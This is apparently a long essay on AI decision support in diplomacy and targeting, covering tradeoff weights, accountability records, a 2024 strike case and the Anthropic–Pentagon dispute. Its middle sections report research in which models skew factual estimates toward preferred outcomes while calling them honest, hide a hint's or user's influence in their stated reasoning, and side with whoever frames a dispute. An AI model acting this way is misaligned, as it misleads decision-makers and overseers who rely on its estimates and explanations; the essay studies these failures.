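People make some value choices when they give a system its goal. In *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, Slunkin (2025) argues for much wider use of AI in the US State Department. He imagines software telling negotiators that mentioning a 1963 treaty, offering to develop an oil field jointly and compromising on a prisoner exchange "increases the likelihood of a deal by 34 percent". The goal here is a deal, and the figure leaves out who goes free and what the oil is worth. A negotiator who relies on it alone is assuming that any deal is better than none.

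Other choices depend on what the system counts. Neil Renic, a lecturer in military ethics, blames part of the American failure in Vietnam on a narrow theory of victory that measured success in enemy dead (*AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, 2026). Renic adds that American leaders relied on irrelevant and often inaccurate statistics while dismissing Vietnamese history and culture. Better software would have made the body count more precise without correcting the theory behind it. The recommendation also depends on which options people enter, since the ministry's system could not have favoured a telephone call that nobody had entered.

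The threshold for a warning contains a value choice that looks purely technical. Suppose a missed attack does harm *M* and a false alarm does harm *F*. If the chance of an attack is *p*, a warning is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, so the software should warn whenever *p* is above

*F* / (*F* + *M*)

An engineer who sets the alarm threshold at a 10% probability of attack treats a missed attack as nine times as bad as a false alarm, and lowering the threshold to 1% makes it 99 times as bad. A naval officer might accept either figure, but he would want to know which one his ship was using, especially if a false alarm could lead the crew to fire on an airliner.

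Order and wording are the easiest to overlook. The ministry's memo gave the asset freeze far more space than its alternatives. A drafter can also accurately describe the same freeze as "firm economic pressure" or as "a month without wages for the dockworkers".

### Two sanctions packages

Suppose analysts score two sanctions packages from 0 to 10 for the pressure they would put on the neighbour's government and for the harm they would do to civilians. Package A scores 8 for pressure and 6 for harm. Package B scores 5 and 2. The software ranks them by

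score = pressure − *w* × harm

where *w*, the tradeoff weight, is the number of points of pressure that one point of harm cancels out. A scores 8 − 6*w* and B scores 5 − 2*w*, so they are level when *w* is 0.75. A wins below that and B wins above it. With *w* at 0.5, A leads by 5 to 4, and with *w* at 1, B leads by 3 to 2. Anyone who sends the minister a memo with only the words "A is best" has chosen a *w* below 0.75 for her.

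She should see something closer to this:

| | Package A | Package B |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 8 | 5 |
| Civilian harm, best estimate | 6 | 2 |
| Civilian harm, plausible range | 4 to 9 | 2, since the ministry has used these measures before |
| Ranks first if one point of harm cancels out | Less than 0.75 points of pressure | More than 0.75 points of pressure |

The range for A's harm matters because it changes the weight at which B becomes the better choice. If A's harm is 4, A is better at any weight below 1.5. If it is 9, A is better only below about 0.43. A minister whose weight is under 0.43 can choose A without more research, and one whose weight is over 1.5 can choose B. Anyone in between should ask the analysts to find out more about A's harm.

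Few people know their own *w*, and the number can't be interpreted until someone defines what a point stands for. Suppose a point of harm means 1,000 households lose their main income for a month, and a point of pressure adds five percentage points to the chance that the neighbour releases the ship. A minister can then decide whether to choose A over B without any algebra, by asking whether a 15-percentage-point better chance of getting the ship back justifies 4,000 more households losing their main income for a month.

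The formula also rules out some reasonable views. Suppose a package C scores 6 for pressure and 4 for harm. It beats A only when *w* is above 1 and beats B only when *w* is below 0.5, so it never comes first. But a minister who wants the most pressure possible with no more than 5 points of harm would choose C. Staff should therefore show her the options that lose at every weight, unless another option is at least as good on both pressure and harm.

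### Language models have no weight to print

Staff can at least find *w* in a scoring formula and change it. If an aide instead asks a language model to compare the packages, the answer still reflects some balance between pressure and harm, but the model contains no such number for anyone to look up.

The balance may also depend on how the question is put, just as the language of the prompt changed some models' nuclear choices in Touchent's simulations. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) put 14 moral dilemmas to 16 models in two forms, "They should do this" and "They should not do this". A model should judge the action the same way in both. Four small open models appeared to approve of the action 24% of the time with the first wording and 77% with the second. Human coders found that this count overstated approval, though the instability was real. The commercial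 models were mostly steadier, but agreement among models still fell from 73% to 59%. In 13% of the responses that people checked, the reasoning contradicted the verdict.

Making a model more consistent does not necessarily make its judgement better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model changed its verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous moral cases when researchers reversed the order of the options. Further training in moral argument cut this to 6.6%. But when the researchers described the same dispute from each party's point of view, the trained model still sided with whoever was telling the story in 44% of cases, almost as often as before the training. It also accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often.

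A model's preferences can also affect its estimates of fact, so printing *w* may not be enough. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. They told the models that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold, or in other runs below it. An unaffected model's estimate would fall on the side that triggers the donation half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58%. In one run, an earlier Claude model lowered its estimate from 54 million spots to 36 million, below the threshold of 40 million, while repeatedly describing its answer as honest.

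The giraffe question is artificial, and Betley and colleagues note that many of the biases they found were small and that they did not test high-stakes work. They also developed most of the tests on Claude models, so the results do not rank models fairly. But the same thing could happen with package A. A model biased against the sanctions could put civilian harm at 7 instead of 6, and the minister would see an ordinary estimate.

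Staff can adapt the researchers' method. They could ask the model to estimate A's civilian harm many times, telling it in half the runs that a high figure will stop the package and in the other half that it will not. If the estimates differ between the two halves, something other than the evidence is affecting them.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A minister might ask the model to explain its recommendation. Reasoning models write a working text, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and researchers call it faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer. They usually test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

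Tests differ widely in how often they find that reasoning models disclose a hint's influence. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 did so 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that a later test by other researchers gave 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young's own test of 12 open models produced rates from 40% to 90%. Part of the spread comes from how responses are classified, since three methods applied to the same responses gave rates up to 13 percentage points apart.

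Using a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in the working text about 87% of the time, but in the final answer only about 29% of the time. A minister who reads only the finished memo would therefore miss most of them. When models followed the user's own suggestion, they acknowledged it in only 54% of cases. If an aide mentions to the model that the minister favours A, it may make a case for A without mentioning the remark.

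These tests are becoming less informative because newer models often ignore the hints. The giraffe experiments avoid that problem. They found unfaithful reasoning in every leading model tested, though some Gemini and Qwen models often admitted aiming for the good cause.

The working text is more reliable for some tasks than for others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that the text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, and other evidence that a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. A model probably needs written steps to trace a port company through nine ownership records, but may not need them to form a general preference for A over B.

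Staff should therefore check each reason the model gives. Human advisers also give reasons other than the ones that persuaded them, and an adviser with a bad motive can still make a good argument. But a minister who has worked with an adviser for years knows roughly what he tends to leave out, and she can learn that about a model only by testing it.

### Whether war can be treated as optimisation

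Some critics think no display of weights would be adequate for decisions about force. Renic examines two principles from the just war tradition. A state should not start a war without a reasonable prospect of success, and it should avoid limited strikes likely to grow into a wider war. He argues that success has no common scale, although both principles seem suited to a forecasting model. For Ukraine, success could mean retaking Crimea, recovering all the territory Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state.

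Renic gives the example of Libya, where in 2011 a model would surely have predicted, correctly, that NATO and its partners would defeat Muammar Gaddafi's forces. The country then fell apart. Whether the intervention succeeded depends on what kind of peace it was supposed to bring, and no forecast of the fighting could settle that. Renic also notes that will, morale and luck are hard to measure.

Lawyers raise a similar objection about individual attacks. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* summarises work by the legal scholar Taylor Woodcock, who questions how data-driven AI fits an assessment that is "contextual, qualitative, and value-laden". *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) warns that relying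 too heavily on computational models could make civilian harm seem normal. Yet Woodcock had earlier co-written a proposal for a computational model of this assessment, which the institute announced in *New Working Paper on Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under IHL* (2022). Someone could consistently support a model that sets out the considerations but oppose one that decides whether the harm is excessive.

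The best reply to the critics is that ministers already rely on advisers who don't state how they weigh competing aims. An adviser who calls package A "firm but measured" has weighed pressure against harm without showing the comparison. Coyle and Weller (2020), in *'Explaining' machine learning reveals policy challenges*, argue that having to state a system's objectives may expose tradeoffs that had been implicit. Renic concedes that people have a dismal record of predicting wars, and that many experts wrongly expected Kyiv to fall quickly in 2022.

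Models can also make predictions of harm more specific. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, considers an attack on a power grid. Planners using traditional methods would know that a blackout might affect hospitals and water pumps, but not how long it would last or how far it would spread. Software that simulates the grid can estimate both, which makes it harder for a commander to say afterwards that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

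A model might help to reveal its own weights. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models to make choices about homes, loans and holidays according to random weights that the training examples never stated. They calculated each model's actual weights from thousands of choices, then asked the model to report them. The correlation between reported and actual weights was about 0.5, and it rose to about 0.75 after the models were trained to report accurately. Even then, almost half of the variation in the actual weights remained unexplained. Staff would do better to give the model hundreds of invented packages and calculate *w* from its choices.

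Exposing weights can make political agreement harder. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* observes that the aims of many policies are never made explicit. One minister may support package A to get the ship back and another to weaken the neighbour's government, and asking them to agree on *w* could end their support for A. But the people who would lose their wages might think the ministers should already have had this argument.

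Renic is right that no amount of data can determine what a government should count as success. His argument is weaker against using models to forecast consequences, because ministers have to predict these anyway. Governments can use such forecasts and still follow his recommendation, which is to keep some slack in the process so that people have room to weigh legal, moral and political considerations even when that is inefficient.

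### The hopeful case for AI in diplomacy

AI is most valuable to diplomats when it finds an option that eases the tradeoff. A package that scored 8 for pressure and 2 for harm would be at least as good as A and B on both counts, so nobody would need to argue about *w*. Slunkin describes several ways to look for such options. Before talks, negotiators could test proposals against a simulated counterpart to find compromises and see which phrases would cause offence. In late 2024, Ukrainian officials and informal mediators tried a tool from CSIS that drafts alternative ceasefire clauses and identifies who might wreck a settlement.

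He also points to early warning, which could give diplomats time to act before a crisis. The European Commission has a model that forecasts violent conflict in 191 countries one to four years ahead, reportedly with over 98% accuracy. That figure probably overstates the model's skill, because most countries stay at peace or at war from one year to the next, so a forecast of no change would also do well. The useful test is what share of new wars it predicts.

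Simulating leaders with AI could make them harder for everyone to understand. In the Belfer Center's *AI Agents in Diplomacy* (2024), Gerald McMahon suggested that simulated counterparts might bring stability by reducing uncertainty, but leaders who expect rivals to simulate them might hide information or act erratically to mislead the software.

### What people and AI achieve together

Showing an official the tradeoff is worthwhile only if her involvement improves the decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, so a typical person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the combinations did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came in tasks where people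 chose between fixed options. Explaining the AI's advice made no significant difference.

The result of combining people with AI depended on whether the people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment, people alone identified 55% of hotel reviews correctly as real or fake, AI alone 73%, and people with AI 69%. When the same researchers used pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI.

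*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a follow-up on generative AI, found much the same pattern, using AI agents to search and analyse the literature and drawing on 420 papers. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35, though only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons bear on the second figure. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This time, explanations were also associated with larger gains over people alone. Neither finding proves cause and effect, and the researchers checked only a small sample of the agents' work by hand.

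These studies suggest that adding a reviewer may not help with factual questions, such as who owns a port company. They are much less informative about choosing *w*, because the experiments scored people on measurable performance, and there is no agreed way to score a value choice. The link with dividing up the work fits the ministry's split between predicting and weighing.

### Rules for presenting the advice

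An office can require officials to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people followed wrong advice less often when the software made them think first, for example by committing to an answer, than when it only explained its advice. They also liked those designs less. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The rule therefore guards against deference, but officials also lose some good advice. Its protection is limited, since Holbrook's participants had all given a first answer before the robot persuaded most of them to change it.

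Asking the software for options without a ranking stops it from recommending one, but one option still has to come first on the page. Jonathan Koppell and Jennifer Steen studied New York City's 1998 Democratic primary, in which the order of names varied between districts. In 71 of 79 contests, candidates did better when their names came first. An office can give each official the options in a different order, with the same amount of text for each option.

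Someone should also argue the other side, preferably a person who believes it. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a real dissenter stimulated better thinking than a person playing the role. For package A, the dissenter might be the official who runs the ministry's aid programme. If nobody disagrees, a language model can supply the opposing arguments, but it will argue either side fluently, so well-written arguments are not evidence that it is right.

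Consulting a second system takes little effort, and disagreements show staff where to look. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because models can share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) reported that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The second system, like a human reviewer, therefore needs its own evidence.

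The remaining rule, that ministers set weights or limits before they see the options, rests mainly on the arithmetic of A and B. Armed forces have used a similar limit, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs more senior approval. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), from the Hague research institute HCSS, uses it as an example of the numerical thinking that often overshadows humanitarian concerns. A commander with a cut-off of ten may come to treat nine deaths as already approved, so an official still has to justify any harm below the limit.

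A minister may also want to change the weight she chose, *w*, after seeing the ranking. That can be reasonable, because she may realise from a surprising result that the number did not match what she meant. But if she lowers *w* from 1 to 0.5 so that package A comes first, her staff should show her which other packages would also come first at 0.5.

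## Assigning responsibility and keeping records

A minister who lowers *w* so that package A comes first may have to explain the change to a parliamentary committee a year later. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, describes such accountability as a relation in which someone must explain and justify a decision, another body can question her and judge her answer, and she may face consequences.

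If the committee asks the deputy minister why she froze the port company's assets and she replies that the system recommended it, she has told them where the advice came from but not why she accepted it. The committee can still question her, and the prime minister can still dismiss her, but the committee has no reasons to judge. She could instead have replied that she thought the ship was worth a month of lost wages and that sending a frigate risked a war, but she can honestly say this only if she thought so when she signed.

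### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that there may be nobody to blame when a machine causes harm. Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's maker or user responsible because that person controls it and can foresee what it will do. If the machine keeps learning while in use, neither can foresee its behaviour.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon bombed soldiers who were trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could choose badly, the commander did not choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine that does not suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each death.

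The problem remains with decision-support systems even though a person approves each action, because approving an action does not enable her to foresee its effects. The deputy minister could not have predicted the influence of a tradeoff weight she had never heard of.

One reply is that commanders and ministers are responsible for the systems they choose to deploy. A captain who relies on untested software risks other people's lives, even if he could not foresee the particular mistake. This seems right, but it makes him responsible for carelessness, and most war crimes require something closer to intent. The doctrine of command responsibility makes a commander liable for crimes by his subordinates that he should have prevented. If a software error leads an honest analyst to approve the wrong building, no subordinate has committed a crime. The commander may still deserve blame, but only his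 own superiors can act on it, by disciplining or dismissing him.

Another reply is that states remain responsible in international law whatever tools they use. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for the official conduct of its ministries and armed forces, even when they exceed their orders, so there is no gap at this level. But this responsibility is hard to enforce, because a victim usually needs their own government to bring the claim, and an international court can hear it only if the other state has accepted its jurisdiction. And because compensation comes from the national budget, the director who bought bad software has little reason to take more care next time.

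For software that gives advice, the responsibility gap is probably smaller than Matthias and Sparrow feared, because somebody nearly always chose to buy the system, set its weights or skip the tests. The practical problem is finding out who made those choices and not blaming somebody else.

### Blaming the nearest person

The person who last operated a system is the easiest to blame when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator with little control over a system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

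In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact without recognising her as a pedestrian, that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking, and that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Operators in such cases are often partly at fault, as she was, and this gives investigators an excuse not to look for other causes.

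A reviewer who had 20 seconds for each target, as one officer alleged was the case with Lavender, would be in a similar position. Before blaming him, an investigator should ask whether he could have known about the error and whether he had a real chance to refuse. If not, she should ask who decided how quickly he had to work.

Spreading the blame has its own danger, because it can leave no one answerable for the decision. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. In the ministry, an engineer guessed the weight, a filter discarded the report about the coastguard crew, an office delivered the memo late, and the deputy minister signed it. Each person can truthfully say that their part was small. The ministry therefore needs one person, the deputy minister, to answer for the whole decision, including her choice to accept a late memo. It also needs to name who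 is responsible for the weight, the filter and the deadline.

### The double black box

Secrecy makes it much harder to find the people responsible. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks describes an opaque AI system as a black box inside a second one, state secrecy, which keeps the public, the courts and most legislators from seeing how officials used the system.

Secrecy and the difficulty of explaining an AI's output make each other worse. If a committee questions the deputy minister in private, she cannot explain a ranking she does not understand, and any explanation engineers find stays inside the ministry. Civilian systems benefit from outside criticism, since a rejected loan applicant can complain and a journalist can compare thousands of cases. A secret system gets very little such criticism.

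Governments have good reasons for secrecy. For example, a smuggler who learned how the sanctions software works could avoid detection. That risk justifies keeping the details from the public, but not from an inspector with a security clearance.

### The killing of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, after a drone attack killed three of its soldiers in Jordan. In al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, a missile hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing beside it. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer at Central Command, told Bloomberg that machine-learning software from Project Maven had helped identify the night's targets. The software searches satellite images, video and radar for possible targets.

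The military admitted the harm in stages. According to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), a report in late 2024 found it "more likely than not" that the strike had killed two civilians. A general sent the family a two-line letter of condolence, and a report in July 2025 confirmed the death of one man.

Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, and The Independent investigated the strike and asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point", then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. Central Command added that it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in their estimate of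 civilian harm.

These answers are hard to reconcile, because if an investigation had looked for AI, the military should have a way of knowing whether it was used. Airwars, which has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments, says they mainly aim to establish whether a strike harmed civilians, and that none has so far examined the targeting technology. The military may therefore have found "no indication" of AI only because nobody looked for it.

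Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, concluded in comments to The Independent that the military was not keeping records of its targeting assessments. She may be right, but it is also possible that the spokesperson lacked access to classified strike files or did not know which strikes Moore meant.

The investigation could not establish whether software had flagged the car or with what confidence, what the analysts checked, or how much the recommendation influenced whoever approved the strike. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan's August 2026 commentary for the Canadian think tank CIGI, called al-Rawi the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials had acknowledged AI targeting. This slightly overstates the evidence, since Moore was speaking about the whole night's strikes and Central Command has not confirmed that her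 statement applies to this one.

All three parts of accountability were weak or absent. The military gave a contradictory explanation, and the journalists who questioned it could not compel an answer. Nobody is known to have faced consequences. The family says it received no payment from the United States, although the Iraqi Red Crescent offered about £141 towards repairs to the house. An American court would probably not help the family either. In 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a case brought by relatives of two Yemenis killed in a drone strike, because it considered the decision to strike a political question.

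### What a decision record should contain

If the strike file had included an entry for software, someone with access to it could have answered Airwars in a few minutes. Some of the information for such an entry may already be recorded, since the former head of the agency that runs Project Maven said in 2025 that the agency had created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. The label is useful to an investigator only if staff copy it into the file for each strike.

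A decision record for the ministry's asset freeze would need at least these entries.

| Entry | For the asset freeze | Who or what fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | The ranking software, its version number and the weight it used | Software |
| Inputs | The nine thousand reports it searched, the forty it selected and the request it received | Software |
| Output as shown | An exact copy of the memo the deputy minister opened | Software |
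| Changes and reasons | What she altered, what she rejected and why she chose the freeze | The deputy minister |
| Time spent | Opened at 18:40, signed at 19:00, no exhibits opened | Software |
| Dissent | An analyst's view that the coastguard crew acted without orders | Whoever disagrees |
| Legal basis | The article of the sanctions law and the facts that satisfy it | A lawyer, who signs |
| Named owner | The deputy minister for the decision, and an official for the weight | Each of them, by signature |

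Investigators need the output as it was shown because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and the version number and prompt may not be enough to recreate it. An official's dissent should go directly into the record, where she can read it but nobody above her can edit it.

In *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, Khachatryan recommends tamper-resistant records and a named person or team responsible for every stage from data collection to use. One way to detect tampering is a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. Changing even a comma produces a different code. When an official signs a memo, a ministry can send the hash to an inspector while keeping the memo secret. If the inspector later obtains the memo, she can recalculate the hash to check whether anyone has altered the text. The hash does not show whether the memo was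 true when it was signed.

In the targeting office with two reviewers, keeping detailed records would add five minutes to each nomination and cut the day's total from 26 to 24. Delay is the usual objection to such records, but this one seems small. It would be too long for a captain under fire, who can write his reasons afterwards while the ship's software logs the rest.

A more serious objection is that records can create new crumple zones. If the log shows that a reviewer spent eight minutes on a file, his superiors can blame him for rushing, even if they assigned him too many files to spend longer on each. The record should also show how many files he had that day and who set the number. The Senate's draft rules on recording the data and logic behind target selection would help document the software's role, but they would also need to cover reviewers' workloads and who set them.

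### Who can read a secret record

Marijan wants these records to support independent review as well as internal record-keeping. In the United States, the most obvious reviewers are inspectors general, who investigate their own departments and can usually demand any document. Their independence is limited. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's, and the defence secretary can cite national security to block an inquiry into operational plans or intelligence, though Congress must be told.

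Congressional committees can summon officials and withhold money, but they depend on the executive branch to tell them what exists and on members who are willing to read it. It may become harder for committees to get information directly from suppliers. According to a notice published with Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*, Trump had directed federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests for information and to work with it on handling them.

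Judges can read secret evidence in private. In Britain, security-cleared lawyers called special advocates can challenge it on behalf of someone who is not allowed to see it. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, has inspectors who examine secret surveillance and a panel of technical experts who advise him. A similar body could review samples of AI-assisted sanctions files and strikes without waiting for a complaint, which matters because people like the al-Rawi family may never learn that software was involved.

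None of these readers can do much if the record has disappeared. In November 2026 a federal judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve the papers of Project Meridian, a panel on future military technology whose leaders include Elon Musk. The Pentagon had promised to keep them, but the judge considered that it was asking to be trusted without verification. International Business Times UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that the court also did not know how long the Pentagon's contractor kept its files. A ministry has the same problem when its AI supplier stores the logs, so it should set the retention period in the contract.

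### How records fail

A complete record can still mislead if officials write the reasons after the decision. People are good at finding respectable reasons for what they have already done, often without noticing. The rule that a presidential finding must normally come before a covert action guards against this.

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for example, Pete Hegseth announced on social media on Friday 27 February 2026 that he was ordering the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk, and called the decision final. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Emil Michael wrote the four-page memo justifying the label the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on Tuesday. On Wednesday, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

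The law required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. His letter included the finding, but the record did not describe any measure that anyone had considered. Judge Rita Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext. Anthropic also had trouble answering those reasons because a determination dated 3 March did not reach it until 19 March, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

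A form that only requires officials to say whether they considered alternatives encourages this kind of answer. The decision record should require them to list the alternatives they considered and explain why they rejected each one, and it should lock their answers before anyone can sign the order.

Records also fail when the model that made the recommendation writes the reasons for accepting it. If the ministry's software ranks the freeze first and then drafts the deputy minister's explanation, the draft will support that ranking and read well, whatever she thought. The committee would then be reading the software's reasons under her name. She should write the reasons herself, even if they are brief and clumsy. Software can check that she has filled in every entry, and the record should mark any text the software wrote.

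### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In February Hegseth gave it three days to drop those two as well. He threatened to label it a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without them. When it refused, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

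The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and their appointees, not a private company, should decide how the armed forces fight, within existing law. Michael said that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make exceptions, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. He also warned that Anthropic could alter or disable the model during a mission. The government later dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with an update.

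Anthropic replied that it accepted the Pentagon's authority over military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law does not address. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Its lawyer told the appeals court in May that the Pentagon could simply choose not to buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

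Hegseth had used two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts, which reached different results.

| | California district court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law dating from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because the company refused a contract term |
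| Did the company get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Result | The designation and the wider bans are unlawful | The designation stands |

The courts also saw the technical risk differently. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The appeals court noted that Claude had refused some requests from government users. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the appeals court reasoned that a company that can train its restrictions into a model might cause a defence system to "fail to engage". Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority called the prospect of models shutting down during operations "deeply sobering".

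That worry is reasonable, since a commander needs to know beforehand what his software will refuse to do, but the evidence for it in this case was weaker. Lin's order describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the commercial version of Claude, and says that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) also criticises the appeals court, and asks whether a logistics firm that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection would now count as a supply chain risk too.

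Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the rulings can be reconciled on motive because the two laws are worded differently. They are harder to reconcile on whether the Pentagon retaliated against the company for its views. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented from the appeals court's ruling, wrote that Congress had meant the 2018 law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

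For now, the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its systems and defence contract work, while Lin's ruling blocks the broader bans. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the appeals ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one probably will, because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major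 cases since 2018.

### Whether a company's terms can stand in for public law

Anthropic had different reasons for its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance. The weapons restriction was mainly a warning that the model was unfit for that use, because Anthropic had trained and tested it and expected it to make grave mistakes. Makers of aircraft and medicines routinely give such warnings, and an official who overrides one should have to record why. The surveillance restriction depended more on a view of what a government may do to its own citizens, and a software company has no special authority over that.

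The best argument for letting companies set such limits anyway is that nobody else may do it in time. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons, and Congress has not yet passed a firmer rule. In *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020), Deeks argued that technology companies, local governments and foreign allies can check secret government activity when Congress and the courts fail to. A supplier may learn of a use the public never hears about, and it can refuse at once.

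However, contract terms are a poor substitute for law. A company can change them when a large customer asks, as Anthropic did with most of its restrictions. It often can't tell whether the customer is obeying them, since it can't see classified use. The customer can also switch to another company. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. And the al-Rawi family couldn't enforce a contract between the Pentagon and a software company.

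Limits on surveillance and the use of force therefore belong in legislation, which applies to every supplier and which voters can change. A ministry should use its contracts to obtain what only the supplier can provide, such as a list of uses the supplier has not tested, notice before each update, and access to old versions so that investigators can rerun them. The contract should also state who checks for outdated data, to avoid the confusion reported after the Minab strike.

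## Testing whether the person really decides

A decision record can show that a deputy minister spent twenty minutes on a memo, but not whether she would have refused a bad one. Most rules that put a person in charge of software assume that the person would. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials can use discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None requires an agency to find out beforehand whether its staff can catch the software's mistakes.

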